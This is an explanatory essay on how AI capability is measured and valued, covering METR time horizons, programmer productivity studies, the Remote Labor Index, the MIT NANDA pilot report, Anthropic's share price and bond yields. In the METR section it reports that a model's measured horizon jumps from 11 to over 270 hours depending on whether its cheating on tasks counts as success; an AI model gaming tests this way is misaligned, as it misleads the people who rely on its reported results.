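The best-known measure of progress on longer work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff give the same tasks to AI systems and to skilled people, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the chance that the AI succeeds is roughly

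$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It describes how much work the task would be for a person, not how long the AI spends on it.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of roughly tenfold a year.

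METR's time horizon trend has held up well when outsiders re-examined the earlier data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent growth is therefore more impressive than the same proportional growth a few years ago.

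It's much harder to say what a horizon of a week means for an employer. METR's standard tasks come with full instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, who may need far longer than an employee who knows the code. METR warns that AI did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. Even automatic scoring can mislead. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

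The November update also included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing a good experiment is closer to a senior researcher's job than fixing a well-described bug is.

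Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. The comparison uses the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on other tests, and the companies may count success differently, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain by differences in definition alone.

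### Programmers with AI tools

Programming is the best place to look for a payoff outside mathematics, because automated tests can check much of the code and firms have bought AI coding tools in large numbers. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers used AI on some of their own tasks but not others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Willison noted that the developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time.

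The slowdown that people still quote was measured with AI tools from early 2025. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. The true gains are probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed.

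Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses company records to follow 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Active developers averaged about 21 pull requests a month before the order and 44 by April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. The average change also got bigger, so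 developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not explain the whole increase. Comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole firm at once, and He and colleagues can't tell how much of it came from AI. They regard the results as an upper bound for the industry, because this firm was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

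The extra code had to go through review, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Comments from human reviewers also became rarer. The steady reversal rate is reassuring, but it wouldn't reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain in three years.

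Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The effect of using the full set of tools shrank at every stage:

| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
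|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps in the app stores also rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of them had hardly any users.

The drop from one row to the next is a reason to be cautious about claims based on the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation allows for the other parts of a researcher's job but assumes each line of code is worth as much as before.

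Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a "weak-link" model, in which people have to do something with the AI's output before it becomes a product. Let $A$ be the supply of AI-assisted code and $H$ the human work of reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 before AI. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both count equally, which is a simplification, finished output is

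$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Raising $A$ to 2.8 while $H$ stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Even an infinite supply of code would increase it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, almost all further gains have to come from raising $H$, either because people review more or because AI takes over part of the reviewing.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance work that mostly isn't programming. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours per project. The AI has to complete each project in full. People then compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

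When the index launched in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the best score in July 2026 at 16.1%, while Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Either figure is roughly a sixfold rise in nine months. AI improved quickly at work with no automatic checker in the same months that it began to solve open problems in mathematics, but it still failed on about five projects in six.

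That failure rate matters much more in paid work than in mathematics. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values the projects at $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Fable 5 had a computing budget of up to $150 per project. If it used the whole budget every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, counting the failures. The true figure is lower because many projects must have cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to inspect about six pieces of work to find one worth keeping.

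The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People accepted only 6.25%, so they had rejected at least 65% of the work the AI judge passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. Training a model against this AI judge would mostly reward unacceptable work, which is the problem that Lean solves for mathematics.

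The results also cast doubt on applying METR's chart to work in general. Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for AI. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that people do more quickly, such as transcribing music. A mixture like this has no sensible 50% time horizon.

Even a much higher score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already found the client, worked out what they want and gathered the files.

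### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

The most quoted figure about AI in business is that 95% of company pilots bring no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that made headlines in August 2025. The report is by MIT NANDA, a research project on AI agents at the MIT Media Lab. In the first half of 2025, the project's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

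The researchers set a fairly high standard for success. A tool had to move beyond the pilot stage and have a measurable effect, and they looked for the return six months after the pilot. A tool that saved everyone an hour a week wouldn't count if nobody had measured the benefit. The researchers acknowledged that their numbers were rough because they came from interviews rather than company accounts.

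The famous 95% also includes organisations that never tried the tools in question. The report says that 60% of organisations looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% ran a pilot and 5% put one into successful use. On these numbers, the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 75%. The report makes the two rates easy to confuse, because elsewhere it describes the 5% as a share of pilots.

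General chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. Workers at over 90% of the companies also used personal AI accounts for their jobs. Even if this personal use saved a great deal of time, it wouldn't appear in a company's financial records as a return on its AI investment.

The sample can't support a precise figure. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them, and the 52 weren't randomly selected. MIT NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, and its report recommends agents that remember and learn as the remedy.

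The report shows at most that, in early 2025, most of the organisations its researchers reached had no measured profit from custom AI tools. That was bad news for anyone who expected quick returns, but the report didn't test what the models could do. The models have also changed a lot since, so an argument about a bubble in late 2026 needs newer evidence.

### Why more code has not meant more products

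One reading of the programming studies is that firms are now limited by people's attention, or by how many customers want another app, rather than by what the models can do. The models already write far more code than firms can turn into products, so a model that writes even better code will add little. If this is right, investors who expect each improvement in the models to bring a matching rise in revenue will be disappointed.

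On the other reading, firms are slow to adapt and the gains will come later. He and colleagues compare their results to the effect of the computers that firms bought from the 1970s onwards, which raised productivity only after companies had reorganised around them. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the same argument about AI in general. In the weak-link model, $H$ is small today because people still review code the way they did when it was expensive to write.

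Each reading has some support. At He and colleagues' firm, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, as one would expect if old code and habits get in the way. But the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may suit AI better. Output rose as developers used AI more, and AI users didn't clearly pull further ahead after any of three new models came out. This suggests that the gains came more from adaptation than from better models, but the comparison is weak because few developers were still working without AI by then. The flat use of new apps favours the first reading, although Demirer and colleagues couldn't see the software that companies write for themselves.

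AI capability also varies more between tasks than the first reading allows. AI is very good at writing code, but METR's judgement tasks suggest that it is still weak at some of the abilities needed to review code and decide what to build. Firms' slowness to reorganise can't explain the Remote Labor Index results, because an AI can submit an animation without any company reorganising first. For that kind of work, the models' abilities were still the main limit in July.

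Companies founded since 2025 would make a useful test of whether habit limits what older firms gain from AI, because they have no old routines to unlearn. If their programmers release several times as much working software as comparable programmers did before AI, habit is holding the older firms back. If they release only about 30% more, as programmers at older firms do, something other than habit is limiting the gains.

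Researchers could also keep a firm on the same model for two years and count its releases. If slow adaptation limits output, releases should keep rising over that time. A sudden rise after the firm switched to a better model, with the same staff and procedures, would mean that capability had been limiting output.

A more direct test would be for a firm to give AI the final review of a random half of its code changes, then compare the faults customers report in each half over the following year. If the AI-reviewed half had no more faults, people had been reviewing that code out of habit; if it had more, the reviewers were doing something the models couldn't. If the firm released many more updates without more faults but customers still used no more software, the limit would be demand, which neither better models nor faster firms would fix.

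## Whether share prices reveal what AI can do

Experiments inside firms take years, but share prices change every few seconds, so people often use them to judge AI. Anthropic's shares fell sharply on Friday 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus took the calm price after that day's close as a sign that investors agreed with him. On 24 November, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* that the stock was sinking "in spite of the supposed mathematical breakthrough".

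### Anthropic's first days on the stock market

Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83 each, and they began trading on Thursday 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). In between, they reached $115.10, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*).

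The shares kept falling that evening. Techkoll's *Anthropics börsdebut hejdade inte AI-nedgången, SoftBank föll 15 procent* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they lost about 5% in after-hours trading on Thursday. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that they were down more than 10% by 7:25 on Friday morning in New York, before the stock market opened at 9:30.

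The proof was public by 12:08 p.m. at the latest, when the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee posted that mathematicians were excited but "Wall Street less so", with Anthropic's shares down about 12% (Lee (2026), in *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*). The shares had fallen by more than their full day's loss before trading opened. They rose by about 4% in the hours after Lee's post and closed 8.5% down, at about $89. There is hardly any reason to credit the proof with that recovery or to blame it for the fall.

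Almost every AI company's shares fell that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.28%. Nvidia lost 14% after reports that the American financial regulator was examining its accounts, and the neocloud CoreWeave lost 12%.

The sell-off was also weeks old. On 6 November, Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 trillion IPO in doubt as AI sell-off spooks investors* that Anthropic might have to delay its listing or accept a much lower price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. A fund manager quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) called the resignation a "short-term death blow" to the industry, because he expected Nvidia to stop lending to its customers and guaranteeing their debts.

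Reporters and analysts gave several other causes. According to Dina's summary, Bloomberg pointed to the Democrats' sweep in the midterm elections, which could make new data centres harder to approve, and to Apple's plans for its own AI agent. Almazora adds rising interest rates and the fear that spending of perhaps $1 trillion in a year wasn't producing returns fast enough. An investment manager quoted in 凤凰网's *美股收盘* (2026), a Chinese market report, listed slower data-centre construction, scarcer funding and weak growth in technology profits. Of these causes, only the worry about returns has much to do with what the systems can do, and returns also depend on every later step between capability and profit.

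Anthropic's shares touched $76 on 24 November, 34% below their peak of five days earlier, though nobody thinks Claude's abilities had declined by a similar amount. By the end of that week the shares were back above $83, according to *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). Investors were still pessimistic overall. The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008.

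### Why one day can't settle it

Economists have a standard method for isolating the effect of a piece of news on a share, called an event study. They estimate how much the share would have moved anyway, given what the whole market did, and attribute the rest to the news:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R - \beta R_m$$

Here $R$ is the share's return that day, $R_m$ is the market's return, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a $\beta$ of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%.

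Analysts normally estimate $\beta$ from months of earlier trading, but Anthropic had been listed for only one day, so the result depends entirely on the $\beta$ they assume. With a $\beta$ of 1, measured against the Nasdaq, Anthropic's shares fell 3.2 percentage points more than expected. With a $\beta$ of 1.6, which is plausible for an AI company during an AI sell-off, they performed exactly as expected. With a $\beta$ of 2, they did 2.1 points better than expected, which a columnist could have presented as evidence that the proof had limited the fall.

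A real reaction could also have been too small to see. Suppose investors thought the proof raised the chance of some spectacular commercial success by one percentage point, and that success would make Anthropic worth $2.2 trillion more today. The proof would then have added $22 billion, or about 1.3%, to the company's value on a day when its price swung by several times as much.

Monday 23 November would be the best day to look for a share-price reaction, because outside confirmation of the proof came on the Saturday before (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But on that Monday, Anthropic and OpenAI also both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, and Reuters reported that President Trump had seen Huang as a protector of AI models that anyone can download, which compete with Anthropic's.

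The prices of newly listed shares are especially hard to interpret. People who had bought at $83 and could take a quick profit were among the most likely to sell, but some of them had a reason to wait. Almazora reports that the broker Fidelity bars customers from future offerings if they sell within 15 days, and that Robinhood may do so if they sell within 30. With fewer sellers, eager buyers can push the price up further. Individual investors traded about $772 million of Anthropic's shares on the first day, a record for a new listing since at least 2012.

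Coincidences like the one on 20 November are easy to find. Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October, the day OpenAI published its 722 mathematics papers, and then lost 46% in seven weeks, but nobody has suggested that the papers caused the fall.

### What a price of $1.7 trillion assumes

A share price implies something about a company's future sales, but it doesn't directly measure how good its product is. Before trading opened on 20 November, Anthropic's shares were priced at $91.24. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters story, valued the company at about $1.7 trillion at that price, or about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months. Those sales were therefore about $42.5 billion.

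Suppose investors want to earn 10% a year for five years. Let $V$ be the company's value today, $r$ the yearly return they want, $m$ the share of sales that the company keeps as profit, and $k$ the number of times yearly profit at which the shares will then sell. The sales that Anthropic needs in the fifth year are

$$S_5 = \frac{V(1+r)^5}{m \times k}$$

For Anthropic's value to grow 10% a year, it must rise from $1.7 trillion to $2.74 trillion in five years. If the shares then sell at 25 times profit, which is generous for a company that large, Anthropic needs a yearly profit of about $110 billion. If it keeps 25% of its sales as profit, it needs sales of $438 billion. Sales would have to grow about tenfold over the five years, or 59% a year. This assumes that the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If it does issue shares, sales must grow faster.

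| Assumption | Sales needed in year five | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $438 billion | 59% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $730 billion | 77% |
| Profit margin of 35% | $313 billion | 49% |
| Investors want 15% a year | $547 billion | 67% |
| Value of $1.5 trillion, at the $83 offer price | $387 billion | 56% |

The required growth also depends on which shares are counted. The $1.7 trillion is a "fully diluted" value, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet hold. Counting only the shares already issued, Reuters valued the company at $1.2 trillion. The diluted figure is better for someone buying a share, because those people will eventually claim part of the profit. But if Reuters based its multiple of 40 on the $1.2 trillion, yearly sales were $30 billion, and reaching $438 billion would take growth of 71% a year. Using $1.2 trillion to work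 out both current sales and the target brings the required growth back to 59% a year, but lowers the target to $309 billion.

Nvidia's yearly sales rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, so growth like this is possible, but five years of it in a row would be extraordinary. In the base case, Anthropic's sales in 2031 would be about two-thirds of what Zandi, the Moody's economist, expects the entire AI industry to bring in during 2030. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Reuters that at this valuation "the growth plan is largely priced in".

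Small changes in opinion therefore change the price a lot. If investors came to expect growth of 50% a year instead of 59%, the same calculation would give Anthropic a value of about $1.25 trillion, or $67 a share, a fall of 26%. Sales would still multiply more than sevenfold in five years. An investor could make that revision while believing that Claude is the best mathematician in the world.

Higher interest rates can cause a similar fall in share prices even if expected sales don't change. The share from the start of this subject, whose payments begin at one dollar and grow at 4% a year, is worth $25 if investors want 8% a year. If safe bonds start to pay more and investors want 8.5%, it is worth $22.22, or 11% less. In November 2026 ten-year American government bonds yielded around 5%, and traders thought another rise in interest rates in December was almost certain.

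### How a better model can lower the price

Share prices respond to surprises. If investors already expect Anthropic's next model to be much better, releasing such a model leaves the price unchanged, and a smaller improvement may lower it. People who bought Anthropic shares at 40 times sales were already counting on years of improvement.

A surprise about what AI can do can raise a company's expected sales but lower its expected margin. Suppose a new model leads investors to expect 20% more sales in five years, but rivals soon match it, and the resulting price war cuts the expected margin from 25% to 20%. Expected profit changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the company is worth 4% less, even though its customers get a better system at a lower price.

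Mathematicians had worked on VP ≠ VNP since the 1970s, and two companies released proofs of it on the same day. This suggests that a company's technical lead can be very short.

An advance in AI can also hurt AI companies when a competitor makes it. A good AI agent from Apple would be further evidence that AI works, but it would be bad for Anthropic, and Bloomberg reported that investors reacted to the news that way. A free model that anyone can run on their own machines would also show that AI works while hurting companies that sell it. When a capable rival appears, an index of AI shares may fall because there is more AI capability in the world than investors had assumed.

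Better results may cost more to produce. Letting a model work on a task for longer tends to improve its answers but also uses more computing. If a task sells for $1 and the computing behind it rises from 50 to 80 cents, the company's margin on that task falls from 50% to 20%, even if the customer is pleased with the result. A shortage of computing would also hurt AI companies. An analyst at the broker StoneX told Reuters, in remarks that Tangermann quotes, that slower construction of data centres could slow Anthropic's development and so reduce its future revenue.

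A company's share price could also fall because people took its AI's abilities more seriously. Some people, including Yudkowsky, treated the Riemann proof as a warning of dangerous AI. If legislators agreed and restricted the training of stronger models, Anthropic's shares might well fall.

The share prices of companies that AI might replace are probably better evidence of what AI can do than other share prices. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude take over some routine legal and office work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal information, fell by more than a tenth. Investors who sold were betting that the tools would work well enough to take customers away. They had no special knowledge, and lawyers may keep paying for information they can trust. But a fall in those shares is at least what one would expect if AI is getting better.

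### DeepSeek and August 2025

AI share prices diverged from the news about AI in two earlier episodes. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had reported the previous December that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

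A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, companies would buy fewer of them. They were judging how much money Nvidia could make from AI. Their selling would make no sense as a judgement about what AI can do, because R1 was evidence that strong AI was easier to build than people had thought.

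The timing counts against the idea that share prices absorb technical news quickly. The model had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month before the shares fell. Over the weekend, mainly the level of attention had changed, as DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. The market's judgement also looked doubtful fairly soon, as the cloud companies kept raising their spending on chips and Nvidia's shares were above their price before the fall by the end of June.

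OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it disappointing after more than two years of anticipation. Yet the Nasdaq closed at a record high the next day. AI shares fell only on the 19th and 20th, after Altman's remark about overexcited investors and headlines about the MIT NANDA report's claim that 95% of company pilots brought no return. On the 19th alone, the software company Palantir lost about 9% and Nvidia 3.5%.

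Neither piece of news revealed much about what the models could do. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on its software tasks, up from an hour and a half for OpenAI's earlier model o3. That was roughly in line with the existing trend, so people were disappointed because of their expectations, not because progress had halted. The MIT NANDA researchers had measured financial returns from custom tools, mostly built on models older than GPT-5.

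The fall may have had little to do with AI news. Investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates by Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, on the 22nd. Powell hinted at a cut, and technology shares rose again. Commentators who attributed the fall to the MIT NANDA report picked one of several possible causes from that week.

### What bond prices say about transformative AI

Bonds may be a better place to look for beliefs about AI as a whole, because their price doesn't depend on which company wins. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which they first circulated in 2023. It rests on a standard piece of economics. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer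 higher interest rates. In simplified form,

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

where $r$ is the interest rate after inflation and $\rho$ is people's impatience. The growth rate they expect is $g$, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. The last term, $\delta$, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%. Even a one in ten chance of 30% growth would raise the rate by more than two percentage points. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, thirty-year American government bonds paid only about 1.5% above inflation. They concluded that investors did not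 expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next few decades.

The argument doesn't require predicting which companies will succeed, and it covers both rapid growth and extinction. Its weak point is the assumption that traders have thought about the question. Prices are informative about the things traders study for a living, such as a company's products, customers and managers, because traders who judge them well make money and go on to manage more of it. No economy has ever grown at 30% a year, so no trader has made or lost money by forecasting such growth. A trader who expects extinction also has little reason to bet on it, since there would be little time to use the profits.

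In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how bond yields changed when companies released major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The changes were largest for long-maturity bonds. If each release had led investors to expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen.

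Andrews and Farboodi offer two interpretations that fit a simple version of the theory. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts, or they may have come to think that extinction and an end to scarcity were less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, because nervous people save more, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it didn't explain the pattern.

Both readings make more sense as surprises than as beliefs about what AI can do, since the models released in those years were clearly improving. A new model can be better than the last one and still fall short of what investors had feared or hoped for. The theory may also leave out something important. It treats the country as one average person, but AI might make owners of capital richer while workers worry about their jobs and save more. The sample is also small, so a few releases that coincided with other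 economic news could affect the result.

Nobody could have inferred the Riemann proof from bond yields either. On 20 November 2026, the day an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by as much as 0.14 percentage points. Xinhua attributes this to people selling shares and buying government bonds for safety. On the simple theory that yields rise with expected growth, the fall would instead mean that investors expected slower growth. Yields of around 5% were high by recent standards, but American producer prices had risen 6.5% in a year, so inflation is a much likelier reason for them than expectations of an AI boom. Yields were also far below what the theory predicts if most investors expected explosive growth soon.

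Traders who could bet directly on mathematics did react to the proof, sharply raising the odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028. With 37 days left in 2026, they gave a 16% chance of a resolution before the end of the year, which Mowshowitz thought too high. They may have overreacted, but their bets paid out if someone found a proof, so they didn't need to consider profit margins, Nvidia's accounts or the Federal Reserve.

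### What a crash or a boom would show

How much a crash in AI shares should change someone's opinion of the technology depends on how much likelier the crash would be if AI's abilities were overstated. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is much less capable than its test results suggest. She puts the chance that AI shares fall by more than half in 2027 at 70% if that is true, and at 50% if AI is as capable as the results suggest, because investors can overpay for a good technology. Such a fall should raise her estimate from 20% to about 26%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should drop to about 13%.

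Those numbers are invented, but it is hard to choose reasonable ones that make a crash decisive. She would have to think that investors in a capable technology hardly ever lose their money, and the railway and internet manias show that they often do. A crash would, however, be strong evidence that investors had expected larger or earlier profits than they now do. It would also be evidence about debt, since a company that has to repay its loans may sell good assets cheaply.

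The reasons for a crash could reveal much more about AI's abilities than its size would. If large customers cancelled because the systems kept making expensive mistakes, and went back to hiring people, those who doubt AI's abilities would have good evidence for their view, at least for that kind of work. If the same customers cancelled to use a model at a tenth of the price, a company such as Anthropic could lose just as much revenue, but the switch would be evidence in favour of AI's abilities. A crash caused by an accounting scandal at a chip maker would not be evidence either way.

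A rise in share prices is also weak evidence of what AI can do. Prices may rise because AI systems have improved, but also because interest rates have fallen, shares are scarce or buyers expect to resell within a month. When Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price, investors had learned almost nothing about Claude since the previous evening. Several years of profits that match the sums above would be better evidence, particularly if customers kept paying for work that no program can check. Anyone could read those profits in the company's accounts without looking at the share price.

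## Why the public and specialists judge AI differently

AI specialists are much more positive about AI than the general public, but most surveys measure whether respondents expect AI to be good for people, not how capable they think it is. Someone can dread AI because they think it is extremely capable, so the gap doesn't show that either group has misjudged what the systems can do.

Researchers have paid less attention to how capable the public thinks AI is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, but AI with general, human-like ability hardly came up in the surveys and experiments.

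### Whether AI is good and what it can do

The standard comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports its survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. Pew recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Some gap is unsurprising, because people who choose a career in AI are likely to be keener on it than everyone else.

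Public opinion of AI has not improved since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also describes a wide gap between experts and the American public, but it isn't independent evidence because it takes most of its figures from Pew's 2024 data. Its international polling suggests that people in North America and Europe are more pessimistic about AI than people elsewhere. Across 30 countries in 2025, 59% of respondents agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

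Americans who dislike AI don't necessarily think it is weak. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. People who thought AI was useless would be unlikely to give these answers. The answers aren't conclusive, though, because anyone who agrees with Doctorow that bosses will replace workers with AI that can't do the job would also expect fewer jobs.

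The Forecasting Research Institute asks about AI's abilities more directly. *Introducing LEAP* presents the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of 339 experts, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The typical member of the public expected less AI progress than the typical expert in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%.

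The table shows some of these forecasts alongside the answers about whether AI will be good. It also draws on LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers science, and on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI.

| Subject | Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Share who expect AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 23% | 6% |
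| Ability | Year when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2037 |
| Ability | Chance that AI solves a Millennium Problem, or substantially helps to, by 2030 | 20% | About the same |
| Diffusion | Share of American work hours that will involve generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Value | Share who expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years (Pew, 2024) | 56% | 17% |
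| Value | Share who expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 57.5% | 42% |

Readers who look up the work-hours forecast may find a much larger gap, because the AI Index gives the experts' figure as 80%, while the institute's own figure is 18%.

The experts in the last two rows gave almost the same answer, but the public's answers differ by 25 percentage points. The two organisations asked slightly different questions, and opinion may have changed between the surveys. The institute also drew its public panel largely from people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. They probably follow AI news more closely than most people, so the institute may underestimate how far the wider public differs from experts.

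The public and the experts hardly differed in their forecasts about the Millennium Problems, which are the forecasts closest to the events of 2026. Both groups answered in August and September 2025, about a year before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and the experts gave only a 10% chance of success by 2027. Some gave low chances because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Others doubted the technology. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem capable of such creative mathematics "at all", and another cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

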